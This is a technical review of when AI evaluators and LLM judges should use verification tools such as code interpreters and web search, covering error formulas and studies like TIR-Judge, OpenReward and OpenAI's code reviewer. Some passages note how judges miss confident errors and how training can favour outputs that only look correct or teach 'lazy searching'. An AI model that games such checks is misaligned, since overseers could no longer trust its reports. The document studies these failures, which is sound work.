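The threshold applies to the true probability of error, but the evaluator has only an estimate of it. Suppose the museum evaluator wrongly remembers the date as 14 October and estimates its risk of error at 2%. This memory leads it to accept the wrong date and also keeps its estimate below the 8% threshold, so it doesn't search. If it had the same memory but estimated the risk at 15%, it would start with the same wrong verdict but then look the date up.

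The two effects multiply in the formula. The evaluator with good self-knowledge has a final error of 6%. If unwarranted certainty raises $e$ from 0.20 to 0.25, the final error rises to 7.4%. If it instead lowers $h$ from 0.9 to 0.6, the final error rises to 10.8%. Both changes together raise it to 13.4%, a larger increase than the two separate increases added together.

The evaluator with poor self-knowledge leaves 780 responses unchecked and misjudges 140 of them, or 18%. That is more than twice the threshold, so checking these responses would have been worthwhile on average. With good self-knowledge, the error rate among unchecked responses is 2.7%, and not checking them is the right choice.

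An evaluator's stated confidence may not help decide when to check. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a judge predicted the behaviour of dice whose true probabilities the researchers knew. It reported near-certainty when it had no information about the dice.

An evaluator's overconfidence also goes undetected when nobody checks the cases it is confident about. Kiyani and colleagues therefore send a small random share of those cases to the resource-intensive verifier and use the results to adjust the thresholds. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, do the same with several lightweight verifiers. They argue that a verifier that suits easy questions may become overconfident as the questions get harder.

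### What the formula assumes

The formula multiplies $h$ by $r$, which is valid as long as $r$ describes the cases that the evaluator actually checks. A developer who uses the same $r$ to predict the effect of more checking could overestimate the benefit, because the errors an evaluator fails to recognise may also be the hardest to repair. For example, an evaluator that gives 14 October a high probability might treat the old press release as confirmation and dismiss the museum's page as a mistake.

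Suppose the evaluator with poor self-knowledge repairs 80% of the 60 errors it recognises but would repair only 40% of the other 140. Checking everything would then leave an error rate of 13.6% instead of 8%. The threshold for the unrecognised errors would rise to almost 16%, and checking the remaining responses would be barely worthwhile.

A language model used as the check is likely to share some of the first model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judge was confident but disagreed with the dataset's label. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three stronger LLM judges matched the first judge's. Some of those labels may be wrong, but if they are right, a vote among the stronger judges would have repaired only one of the 83 errors. A check can therefore have a high repair rate overall and still repair almost none of the confident errors.

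*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this possibility. Several models vote, and a verifier can replace the majority's answer with its own. The verifier is wrong 2% of the time in ordinary cases, but its error rate may be 50% or 100% in cases of shared failure. The best policy starts with the cases where a check reduces the expected error most, and stops when the expected gain reaches zero. If the verifier's answer always replaces the majority's and is wrong with probability $v$, the threshold above becomes $c/L + v$. With $c/L = 0.02$, the threshold is 4% in ordinary cases and 52% in a shared failure where the verifier is wrong half the time.

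Treating $r$ and $s$ as constant is another simplification. A code interpreter may settle nearly every sum, while a search for a changed date often returns old pages. If $r = 0.95$ and $s = 0.01$ for sums, the threshold for checking them is about 3%. If $r = 0.6$ and $s = 0.1$ for dates, it is about 17%. With a single threshold of 8%, the model would then check too few sums and too many dates. The rates also depend on the generator. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent's work can't in general be carried over to another's.

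The museum case also breaks the assumption of one check per response, since the first search returned two conflicting dates. The formula can still describe the final result if a "check" means the whole series of searches, with $r$, $s$ and $c$ measured for the series. But to decide when to stop, the evaluator has to apply the threshold again after each result, with a new $q$ and new $r$ and $s$ for the next search. A second search that returns the same pages will repair very little. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) shows that repeating a perfect check adds nothing, but leaves open the harder case of repeated checks that can be wrong.

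### The value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves the expected result of a decision, minus the resources spent getting it. For a check, this value is $L[qr - (1 - q)s] - c$, and the threshold is the point where it becomes positive. A check that can't change the verdict doesn't improve the expected result, however uncertain the evaluator is.

*ToolGate* (2026) describes tool calls by AI agents in these terms and notes that a single run shows what happened with the call or without it, but not both. Estimating $r$ and $s$ therefore requires running the same cases twice, as Wu and colleagues did.

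A 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good seems to contradict the 5.9% threshold for free checks. Good showed that someone who maximises expected utility never does worse on average by looking at free information before deciding. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates this with two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet gains $1 if the chosen horse wins and loses $2 otherwise, so it's best not to bet. But if an accurate weather forecast will show that one horse or the other is 75% likely to win, waiting for the forecast and betting on that horse gains 25 cents on average.

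The contradiction comes from treating $s$ as constant. An ideal reasoner with 1% doubt would change its verdict only on very strong evidence, so its corruption rate would fall as its confidence rose. But a real evaluator may abandon a well-founded verdict because of one bad web page. Neth shows that Good's proof assumes that people are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Without that certainty, refusing free information can be rational.

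### Costly state verification

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a related decision in lending. A borrower invests in a project, and only the borrower sees what it earns. An audit would reveal the earnings to the lender, but audits cost money. Before the project starts, the two agree on which earnings will lead to an audit and what the borrower will pay in each case.

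If the payment without an audit depended on the borrower's word, the borrower would always claim whatever made it smallest. So the payment has to be the same in every unaudited case. In audited cases, the payment and the cost of the audit must together come to less than that fixed amount, or the borrower would avoid the audit. Townsend shows that, under certain assumptions, the best contract of this kind calls for an audit only when earnings fall below a cutoff. This resembles ordinary debt, with a fixed repayment and a costly investigation if the borrower defaults. (He also shows that random audits can do better than a fixed cutoff.)

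Townsend's audits never make mistakes, so $r = 1$, $s = 0$ and the checking threshold would be $c/L$. His borrower also knows the truth and may gain by hiding it, whereas an evaluator that remembers an outdated date doesn't know the date is wrong. The borrower's incentive is closer to that of a generator rewarded in training for favourable verdicts, because such training can favour responses that only look right. Townsend's audits cover the reports that would save the borrower money if nobody checked them. The equivalent for a generator would be to check responses that look convincingly correct, but a threshold on the evaluator's uncertainty tends to skip those.

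Recent work applies similar models to paying for AI output. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the client pays a fixed cost to observe the quality of the work. A small cost doesn't change the client's best contract, but a large one can make an LLM not worth using. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) is closer to the decision to check, because the client sees a first result before choosing whether to pay for an inspection. In both papers the client pays for the check, and the AI's developer can't declare it unnecessary.

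## Leaving the decision to the evaluator's own judgement

A prompted evaluator with tools can decide that a check is unnecessary. Its instructions are to use the listed tools where they would help, and the model that gives the verdict also decides whether to check it.

This arrangement needs no training, so developers can use it with closed models that they can't alter. Findeis and colleagues contrast their system with Themis, an earlier tool-using evaluator that needs a special architecture and fine-tuning. A prompted evaluator can also handle many kinds of task. It can run a program, look up a date, or judge a poem without tools, whereas someone writing rules has to foresee each case.

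The error formula also supports leaving the decision to the evaluator. If the evaluator can tell to some extent when its verdict is unreliable, its recognition rate $h$ will be higher than its needless-check rate $f$, and its checks will reduce error more than random ones. A stronger model should be better at this, so the same prompt would produce better decisions with each new model, without retraining or recalibration. There is less evidence that evaluators have this ability, and that it improves in stronger models, than there is that tools help.

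### The Evaluation Agent

Findeis and colleagues at Apple and the University of Cambridge built the Evaluation Agent, a pairwise judge with three tools. A language model first reads each response together with the user's request and fills in a short questionnaire. The one question for the code tool is whether the text might benefit from running code. For the maths tool, the model answers whether the text involves mathematics or arithmetic that may benefit from careful checking.

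For the fact-checking tool, the model answers five questions. It says whether the text contains facts that a web search could check, whether the text could come from a wiki page, whether it solves a maths problem and whether it gives a word count. The model also rates, from 0 to 5, its confidence that a search would help to select the better response. Each tool has fixed logic that uses the answers to decide whether to run it. The maths tool needs only one yes to run.

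The model therefore uses its judgement to answer narrow questions, mostly about the text. Only the 0-to-5 rating comes close to measuring whether the model is in doubt, and the model gives no unaided verdict at this stage. You et al. distinguish checks that a designer prescribes, those the evaluator plans from the initial input, and those it revises as evidence arrives. The Evaluation Agent mostly plans its checks from the initial input.

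Each selected tool then runs once per response:

- The fact-checker splits the response into separate statements, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and searches the web. The model decides how many searches a statement needs, up to three by default, and marks the statement as true or false. Findeis and colleagues adapted this procedure from SAFE, a 2024 fact-checking method, and dropped its test of whether each fact is relevant.
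- The code tool is OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write its own tests and run them over several steps. Only its final conclusion reaches the judge.
- The maths tool is the same interpreter with a prompt that casts it as a maths tutor. Findeis and colleagues added it after the general code tool did poorly on mathematics in preliminary tests.

Finally, a model reads both responses with the tool results, writes a short justification and picks one. If the questionnaire selected no tool, the agent returns the verdict of an ordinary judge instead. If it selected tools for only one of the two responses, the agent chooses between these two methods at random.

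### What the tools gained

Ordinary judges already scored close to 100% on parts of the standard benchmark, RewardBench, so Findeis and colleagues built harder sets of pairs. They compared the agent with four ordinary judges. Two used a minimal prompt asking for the better text, one with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other with GPT-4o. The third came from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and used GPT-4 Turbo. The fourth came from the ArenaHard benchmark and used GPT-4o with a long prompt that makes the judge write its own answer first. The figures below are the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the reference label.

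| Pairs | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 long factual answers | Minimal prompt, GPT-4o | 63 | 81 |
| 100 long factual answers | ArenaHard | 78 | 80 |
| 310 hard programming problems | Minimal prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 71 |
| 310 hard programming problems | ArenaHard | 38 | 72 |
| 483 maths problems (RewardMATH) | Minimal prompt, GPT-4o | 75.4 | 92.8 |
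| 483 maths problems (RewardMATH) | ArenaHard | 87.9 | 92.6 |

The gain was largest on hard programming. Each pair consisted of a reference solution to a competition problem and a program by GPT-4 that failed the tests. The ordinary judges, which only read the code, all did worse than a coin toss. They agreed with the label on only 26% to 42% of pairs, perhaps because they preferred the style of model-written code. Part of the gain therefore comes from undoing a bias that this dataset brings out, but the agent's 72% agreement is still 22 points better than a coin toss.

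For the factual pairs, GPT-4o mini wrote two similar answers, and the researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of them. Tools added 18 points to the minimal judge but only 2 to ArenaHard. The agent itself was almost the same in both cases, because it used its tools on nearly every pair and rarely fell back on the ordinary judge. What differed was the starting point. Moving from the minimal prompt to ArenaHard's gained 15 points without any tool, which is most of what the tools gained. (Human annotators agreed with the labels 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.)

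The results on mathematics were mixed. Besides RewardMATH, Findeis and colleagues used 116 school problems from GSM8k that GPT-4o had failed to solve, and paired each wrong answer with the reference answer. The agent scored only about 56% on these pairs, and ArenaHard without tools beat every version of the agent.

One of these problems shows why an interpreter may not help. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and brings in $7.50 a year after expenses, and the question is how many years it will take for the owner to start earning money. GPT-4o answered 12, but the reference answer is 13 because the owner only breaks even in the twelfth year. Both responses contain the same correct division, so running it doesn't show which answer is right.

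### How well the agent chose

Findeis and colleagues found that the agent judged no tool useful and fell back on the ordinary judge for 0.2% of the programming pairs, 0.3% of the GSM8k pairs and 2.2% of the factual pairs. It did so for 73.9% of 1,554 RewardBench pairs covering general conversation and safety, for which the tools weren't designed. So the questionnaire almost always identifies the intended kinds of text, but it also sends about a quarter of the other pairs to a tool.

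Those extra checks lowered agreement on the RewardBench pairs by at most about two points overall. The whole loss must come from the quarter of pairs where the agent used a tool, because on the rest it falls back to the ordinary judge's verdict. A two-point loss overall would mean a loss of seven or eight points on the pairs where it used a tool.

The researchers also read 30 of the cases in which the agent used a tool and got the verdict wrong. In 9 of them, it had chosen an unsuitable tool. Some of these 9 involved dangerous requests, where the agent should have preferred the response that refused, but it fact-checked both responses and preferred the more accurate one. The ordinary judge was also wrong in 18 of the 30 cases, including 6 of the 9 with an unsuitable tool.

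These figures are not recognition rates or needless-check rates, because those depend on whether the unaided verdict was right. But on the hard programming pairs the agent checked practically everything, as an evaluator with a fixed rule to run all code would, so $h$ and $f$ were both close to 1.

This did no harm on hard problems, but it did on easy ones. On simple programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4-class judges were right over 97% of the time without tools, and the agent lowered agreement by up to nine points. A fall of that size from 97% would mean that the tools spoiled at least 9% of the right verdicts. Findeis and colleagues suspect noise from the code interpreter. An evaluator that checked only where it was in doubt would have left most of these pairs alone, but the question of whether a text might benefit from running code gets much the same answer for easy programs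 and hard ones. (On short factual answers and simpler maths, the agent held level or improved.)

They advise anyone adding a tool to keep its domain narrow, so that it runs only where it is very likely to help. This is sensible, but it moves some of the decision from the evaluator back to the developer.

Giving the model more freedom made the results worse. In one experiment, the researchers removed the questionnaire and let GPT-4o decide when to use a search engine and a code interpreter, which they provided through OpenAI's standard interface. Across four datasets, the judge with tools did about as well as the judge without them, or worse. With ArenaHard's prompt, it often failed to state its verdict in the required format. Findeis and colleagues also found that early, less structured prototypes of the agent were too unreliable to be practical. This is fairly direct evidence against letting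 models of GPT-4o's generation decide for themselves how to use the tools. However, GPT-4o is now long out of date, and newer models may do better.

### Searching when needed

*Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to leaving the decision to the model. Its evaluator, VERA, judges the written reasoning behind a piece of coding work, since a model can reach a correct program by faulty steps. VERA is prompted to verify specific technical claims by web search "when needed", with examples such as library functions and language features. It then scores the reasoning from 1 to 10. A second call to the model lowers the score if the reasoning ignored an ambiguity in the task.

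In one case, a model had to write a function that resets a program's logging system, and its plan began by calling Python's `logging.shutdown()`. Two earlier evaluators gave the plan 3 out of 3 and 4 out of 5. VERA searched for the function and found that it is meant to be called when a program exits, and that nothing should use the logging system afterwards. It scored the plan 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

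Li and colleagues also ran VERA without search. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect reasoning, where 0.5 is chance. All three judges use GPT-4o mini.

| Task | Pieces of reasoning | Ordinary judge | VERA without search | VERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing functions | 230 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Resolving issues in real projects | 111 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
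| Summarising code | 139 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Finding bugs | 252 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Search helped on all four tasks. It helped most on issues in real projects, where VERA without search did no better than chance, though that result is imprecise because only 21 of the 111 pieces of reasoning were correct. On the other three tasks, VERA had most of its advantage over the ordinary judge even without search. Some of this advantage may come from VERA's prompt, which includes a warning that most AI-generated reasoning contains errors and an instruction to find them. This prompt might also make the judge search more often than a neutral one would.

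This ablation removes the tool, so it compares searching when the judge chooses to with never searching. It does not show whether the judge picked the right claims to look up, or whether searching every time would have worked as well. Even with search, VERA would rank an incorrect piece of reasoning above a correct one about three times in ten.

### Deciding what to search for next

An evaluator can also use its judgement after the first check. In *TALE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) describe a judge with the same loop of query, evidence and reflection as their SAGE. Both systems search in every evaluation, so the model decides only what to look for and what the results mean.

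This is probably the easier decision. In the museum case, an evaluator that has searched once only needs to detect that two pages give different dates. Before the search, it would have had to question its recalled answer without any conflicting evidence. Badshah and colleagues report that SAGE's verdicts reached "substantial to perfect agreement" with human evaluations on several question-answering benchmarks. This is good evidence that models can direct a search once it has begun, but the experiments don't test whether a model would start one when needed.

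### Code reviewers in daily use

The largest deployments are in software development, where programmers submit each change to a shared codebase as a pull request for others to review. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a reviewer that reads the codebase, follows dependencies, and runs code and tests. Once a team turns it on, it automatically reviews each pull request when the author marks it as ready. A fixed rule starts the review, but the model decides what to read and run.

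Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* how OpenAI developed its code reviewer. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5 had not yet been specially trained for review, so this result is the best evidence here that a strong model can use tools well from a prompt alone. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of repository access from that of running code, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the surrounding code, which any reviewer would need, rather than from testing.

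The version OpenAI deployed did have special training, which improved the results further. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for using tools than for prompting.

Trębacz and colleagues put precision (the share of comments that are right) ahead of recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer finds), because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want comments that maximise

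$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{human verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct comment saves, $C_{\text{human verification}}$ is the cost of having a person confirm it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the damage from a wrong one. This expression applies to the decision to comment, which comes after any checks. But it also gives the reviewer a reason to check, since a test that reproduces a suspected bug raises $P(\text{correct})$, and a test that fails to reproduce it may prevent a false alarm.

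In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5 with repository access and a specially designed set-up. In daily use, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, compared with 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These shares are only a rough guide to precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. Over 80% of the reactions that developers left on comments were positive.

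Recall is harder to measure, since nobody has a full list of the bugs. Trębacz and colleagues tested whether the reviewer could find issues that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of them even with little compute, and more compute mostly reduced false alarms. The test doesn't count problems that both versions miss, which matters because the generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model. Recall was also consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

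OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, uses a similar bot on its own pull requests. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines precision as the share of the bot's suggestions that authors incorporated, and measures recall against the suggestions that authors incorporated. Both measures treat the author's decision as correct. The company also reports that the average time to merge a pull request has fallen by 58% since it introduced the bot. This is a before-and-after comparison, and it measures speed rather than review quality.

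A second OpenHands agent installs the changed software and tries it as a user would, by opening pages, running commands and sending requests. The agent must always try the software, but it chooses how. If several fundamentally different approaches fail, OpenHands has it report what it couldn't verify. This partial abstention is more useful to a developer than a confident guess.

### Permission to check, but no reason to

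The main objection to this approach is that an instruction to search "when needed" lets the evaluator check but gives it no way to tell when it should. The right decision depends on the probability that the unaided verdict is wrong, which the prompt doesn't supply. The evaluator also gets no feedback from a skipped check on whether that check was needed.

The mistakes of unaided judges make this worse. According to Badshah and colleagues, judges without search systematically accept too many wrong answers and make up reasons for accepting them. A judge that has just produced a reason why 14 October is correct has little cause to look it up. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,069 mistaken scores from three earlier evaluators. Of the mistakes that involved failing to verify a claim, 85% were high scores for incorrect reasoning. If language models also overstate their own competence,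 the evaluator will skip many of the checks it most needs.

One reply is that the evaluator only has to recognise the kind of claim in front of it, without doubting its own verdict, which is how most of the Evaluation Agent's questionnaire works. A model that is certain about 14 October can still recognise that a web search could check an exhibition's opening date. This seems right, but like a rule that sends every date to the search engine, it leads to needless checks, and the HumanEval results show that these can do harm when unaided verdicts are already good. It also gives up the claim that the evaluator concentrates its checks where it has doubts. The method becomes close to a fixed rule, with a language model to recognise the cases it covers.

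The other reply is that models are improving. Findeis and colleagues expected freer designs to become practical with more capable models, and some evidence supports this. Without the questionnaire, GPT-4o gained nothing from tools, while GPT-5 reviewed code better once it could explore the repository and run programs. But the two tasks are very different, and a model can get better at using a tool's results without getting better at deciding when to call it.

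Testing how well the evaluator decides when to check would take a third run of the same cases, beyond the two needed to estimate $r$ and $s$. In this run the evaluator would choose when to check, and researchers could see whether it chooses the verdicts that checking would correct. Xu and colleagues train the judge to use a code tool, rather than relying on a prompt to get untrained Qwen models to decide when to check.

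## Training the evaluator to decide

A prompted evaluator that skips a check gets no feedback on whether the check would have changed its verdict, but training can provide it. A developer collects cases with known answers, has the model judge each one several times with a tool available, and rewards the attempts that end in the right verdict. If the tool tends to help on some kinds of cases, the model becomes more likely to call it on similar ones, without the developer having to describe them in advance.

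The usual method is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same case. An attempt with reward $R_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a judge makes eight attempts at one case and earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. It runs code in four attempts and gets three of them right. In the other four it only reads the response, and gets one right. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one of −1. The attempts with code add up to +2 and those without to −2, so the judge will run code more often on cases like this.

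This is close to the paired comparison needed to estimate $r$ and $s$, provided the judge attempts the same case both with and without running code. If all eight attempts run code, or none does, their rewards give no information about whether to check. And if all eight verdicts are right, the rewards are equal, so training does not discourage needless calls.

### TIR-Judge and its training data

In October 2025, Xu and colleagues at Google and Emory University released TIR-Judge, a trained judge named for "tool-integrated reasoning". They built it from Qwen3, a family of open models, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its only tool is a Python interpreter.

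A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with its reasoning, code and output. In one example, the generator had to write a letter entirely in capitals, using O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a short program that found 58 Os in response A and 60 in response B, and also found that B wasn't all in capitals, so it chose A. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted by reading and got 23 and 20. It decided that both responses had failed, but preferred B because it supposedly had more Os.

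During training, the model gets the interpreter's output as context but doesn't learn to predict it. If it did, it might memorise results instead of learning to write the code that produces them.

The training set has 26,361 examples, nearly all of them pointwise or pairwise. Some suit code and some don't:

| Subject | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 8,036 |
| Programming | 6,472 |
| General helpfulness | 4,000 |
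| Other reasoning | 3,590 |
| Instructions that a program can verify | 3,263 |
| Safety | 1,000 |

Xu and colleagues had open models write responses for much of the mathematics and reasoning data, then compared these with known answers. People labeled the helpfulness and safety data. The mixture is meant to teach the judge when running code helps and when reasoning is enough.

### The reward

Each attempt earns

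$$R = R_c \times (0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{I}[R_t = 1 \wedge R_f = 1])$$

$R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. In pointwise judging, the verdict matches if the better response receives the higher score. $R_t$ is 1 if all the code runs without errors and the judge makes at most three calls. $R_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise.

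A correct verdict in the right format therefore earns $1 \times (0.1 + 0.9) = 1$, and a wrong verdict earns 0 regardless of format. Xu and colleagues also wrote a rule into $R_f$ by hand that gives the judge the format reward on prompts about safety or general helpfulness only if it uses no tool. A correct verdict on a safety prompt thus earns only 0.1 if the judge called a tool, even if the code ran perfectly.

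The judge therefore learns partly from outcomes and partly from a rule based on the prompt's topic. The question about the museum's tickets would probably count as general helpfulness. A judge that ran one line of Python to confirm the £70 total, and then gave the right verdict, would receive a tenth of the reward it would get for giving that verdict without running code. On such prompts, a check would raise the expected reward only if it made a right verdict more than ten times as likely, which is impossible for a pairwise judge that is already right half the time.

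The paper by Xu and colleagues prints two sets of instructions for the judge. One offers Python. The other doesn't mention it and asks whether a response is correct "while being harmless", which suggests that it was used for the safety and helpfulness prompts. If so, the researchers decided against checking those responses with Python before the judge saw them.

On the other subjects the reward is much better designed. A verdict without code can also earn 1, and up to three working calls cost nothing. Let $q$ again be the probability that the unaided verdict is wrong. On average, working code earns the judge more than no call when

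$$q > \frac{s}{r + s}$$

This is the threshold that the error formula gives for a free check, which is 5.9% with the values used there. If 5% of the judge's calls fail with an error, regardless of whether the verdict is right, the threshold rises to about 11%. A reward for right verdicts can therefore favour the most accurate policy without anyone estimating $q$, $r$ or $s$, but it gives the judge no reason to skip calls that are unnecessary but harmless.

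### Reinforcement, filtering and fine-tuning

Small models start out poor at using tools, so Xu and colleagues tried two ways of preparing them. For TIR-Judge-Distill, they fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 successful trajectories from a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and then applied reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero had no such teacher and learned from its own attempts:

1. Xu and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to the original model.
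2. The resulting judge makes four attempts at each prompt.
3. They keep the attempts with a right verdict, the required format and no code errors. From these they choose one per prompt, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the chosen attempts and apply reinforcement learning again.

They then repeat steps 2 to 4, using the version that does best on held-out examples. The whole process took 29 hours on eight H100 processors and cost an estimated $690.

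The preference for fewer calls in step 3 does discourage checking, but case by case rather than by topic. If the judge was right both with and without code, the fine-tuning data will tend to show it answering without code. However, a pairwise judge that guesses at random four times has a 15 in 16 chance of being right at least once, and a lucky guess is short and makes no calls, so the filter may also teach the judge to skip checks it needs.

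Filtering and fine-tuning without reinforcement learning brought only modest gains. Adding the full cycle helped substantially the first time and somewhat more the second.

### What training changed

The main benchmark, PPE Correctness, has five parts with checkable answers. One is based on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can verify, such as the request for a letter with 40 Os. The figures below are percentages of correct verdicts.

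| Judge | PPE, pointwise | IFEval part, pointwise | PPE, pairwise | IFEval part, pairwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1 | 57.4 | 65.5 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with tool | 56.7 | 34.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 71.0 | 83.0 | 73.0 | 85.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 70.3 | 77.8 | 75.7 | 80.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 61.9 | 63.9 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash with tool | 67.1 | 73.5 | 78.0 | 84.0 |

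Giving the tool to the untrained Qwen3-8B made its pointwise verdicts worse and barely changed its pairwise ones. Its pointwise result on IFEval fell 23 points to 34.0%, which is surprising because IFEval's instructions are well suited to checking with code. A judge that gave every response the same score would have reached 50%, since ties earn half credit. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to weak code-writing, but they found syntax errors at a rate of only about 5%, which seems too low to explain it.

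Training reversed this. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 9.2 points higher than the plain Qwen3-8B in pointwise judging and 10.2 points higher in pairwise judging. Most of the pairwise gain came from tasks where a program can check the answer. Accuracy rose by 22.4 points on IFEval, 13.8 on mathematics and 11.0 on programming, but by only 2.8 and 1.2 on the two sets of exam questions that depend more on knowledge.

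Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no special training as a judge, did better with the tool on PPE but worse on RewardBench, which has more chat and safety content. Its pairwise accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.4% to 90.1%, with drops in all four parts of the benchmark. This fits the uneven gains You and colleagues found for agentic judges. Xu and colleagues attribute such drops to a turn limit, since Gemini sometimes made too many calls and never finished properly. If so, the model was bad at stopping, and a higher limit might have recovered some of the loss.

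Comparing TIR-Judge with Qwen3-8B mixes the effect of the tool with that of the training. Xu and colleagues therefore trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with the tool was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, so the tool itself helped where code applies. The text-only judge did slightly better on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench, another benchmark. This may be because the rule against tool calls on those subjects didn't prevent every needless check, or because training to write code made the judge worse at judging prose.

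In another experiment, judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning did poorly on the other subjects, and judges trained on the full mixture did better. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of prompts that call for tools. That makes sense for the chat-only judge, which would rarely have had a reason to run code. The results mean that a developer who trains a judge for one domain can't assume its behavior will carry over to another.

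A Python interpreter also can't supply facts such as an exhibition's opening date. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several responses, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B averaged 73.4% against 76.5% for the much larger Claude Opus 4, but on factual questions it scored only 64.8% against 82.7%.

### Learning to search

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge based on Qwen-2.5-7B to compare two long factual answers. The judge searches Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv and medical literature on PubMed. To make the training pairs, they had a model write a question from a document and answer it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one, so nobody has to label the pairs.

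The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \text{sign}(R_{\text{EM}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for choosing the right tool, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A right verdict with the right tool earns 1.5, and a wrong verdict earns nothing whatever the judge searched.

Hu and colleagues also tried three variants of this reward. Doubling the weight of the bonus made no significant difference. The other two variants give the most direct evidence on whether rewarding outcomes alone can teach a judge to check. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge avoided the tools and predicted the answer directly, which they call "lazy searching", and it became less accurate. When they gave the bonus for tool use even on wrong verdicts, the judge searched far too much.

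The small model's limited searching does not fit well with the argument that opened this section, that rewarding correct verdicts should teach a judge to search when searching helps. Perhaps its early searches were so poor that it stopped searching before it had learned to use the results. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) reports a similar problem in training models to process images with tools, where rewarding only the outcome often led to abnormal rates of tool calls.

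The bonus prevents lazy searching but also distorts the decision to check. If a right verdict receives a reward of 1 without a search, as the description implies, and 1.5 with a suitable one, then searching increases the expected reward even when the judge is certain, unless it turns more than a third of the right verdicts wrong. The instructions also encourage the judge to search whenever evidence would be useful. This may be harmless for long factual answers, where searching nearly always makes sense, but it teaches the judge more about which source to consult than about whether to consult one.

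In one example from the paper, the judge was asked to compare two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It first noted that answer A was more detailed. It then searched Wikipedia, found material on Slavic influences, and chose A for being more detailed. The verdict was right, but the judge would probably have reached it without the search.

OpenReward averaged 91.3% on three test sets made in the same way as the training data. Another judge, RM-R1, reached 68.0% after further training on the same pairs without tools, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 63.2% when prompted to use search. The gap over RM-R1 is too large to dismiss, but the test sets inflate a trained judge's score. The wording of an answer can reveal that it was written without the document. One printed example starts by complaining that "the provided information" doesn't cover the question. The search tools may also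 return the document the question came from. On two outside benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, well above RM-R1's 70.5% but about level with RRM-7B, a judge without tools that had far more training data.

### Python calls on mathematics

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to rewarding outcomes alone. Its judge marks solutions to mathematics problems as true or false. One pass follows the solution from the premises to the conclusion, and another works backwards from the conclusion to check whether it meets the problem's conditions. The judge may run Python up to three times in either pass. It receives +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with no bonus or penalty for calling a tool.

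Before this stage, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model, Qwen3-4B, on 15,000 examples of successful verification, including tool use. That may be why it didn't stop using the tool, as OpenReward did when training rewarded only the verdict. Mathematics may also be easier to learn from, because a line of Python gives a clearer answer than a page of search results.

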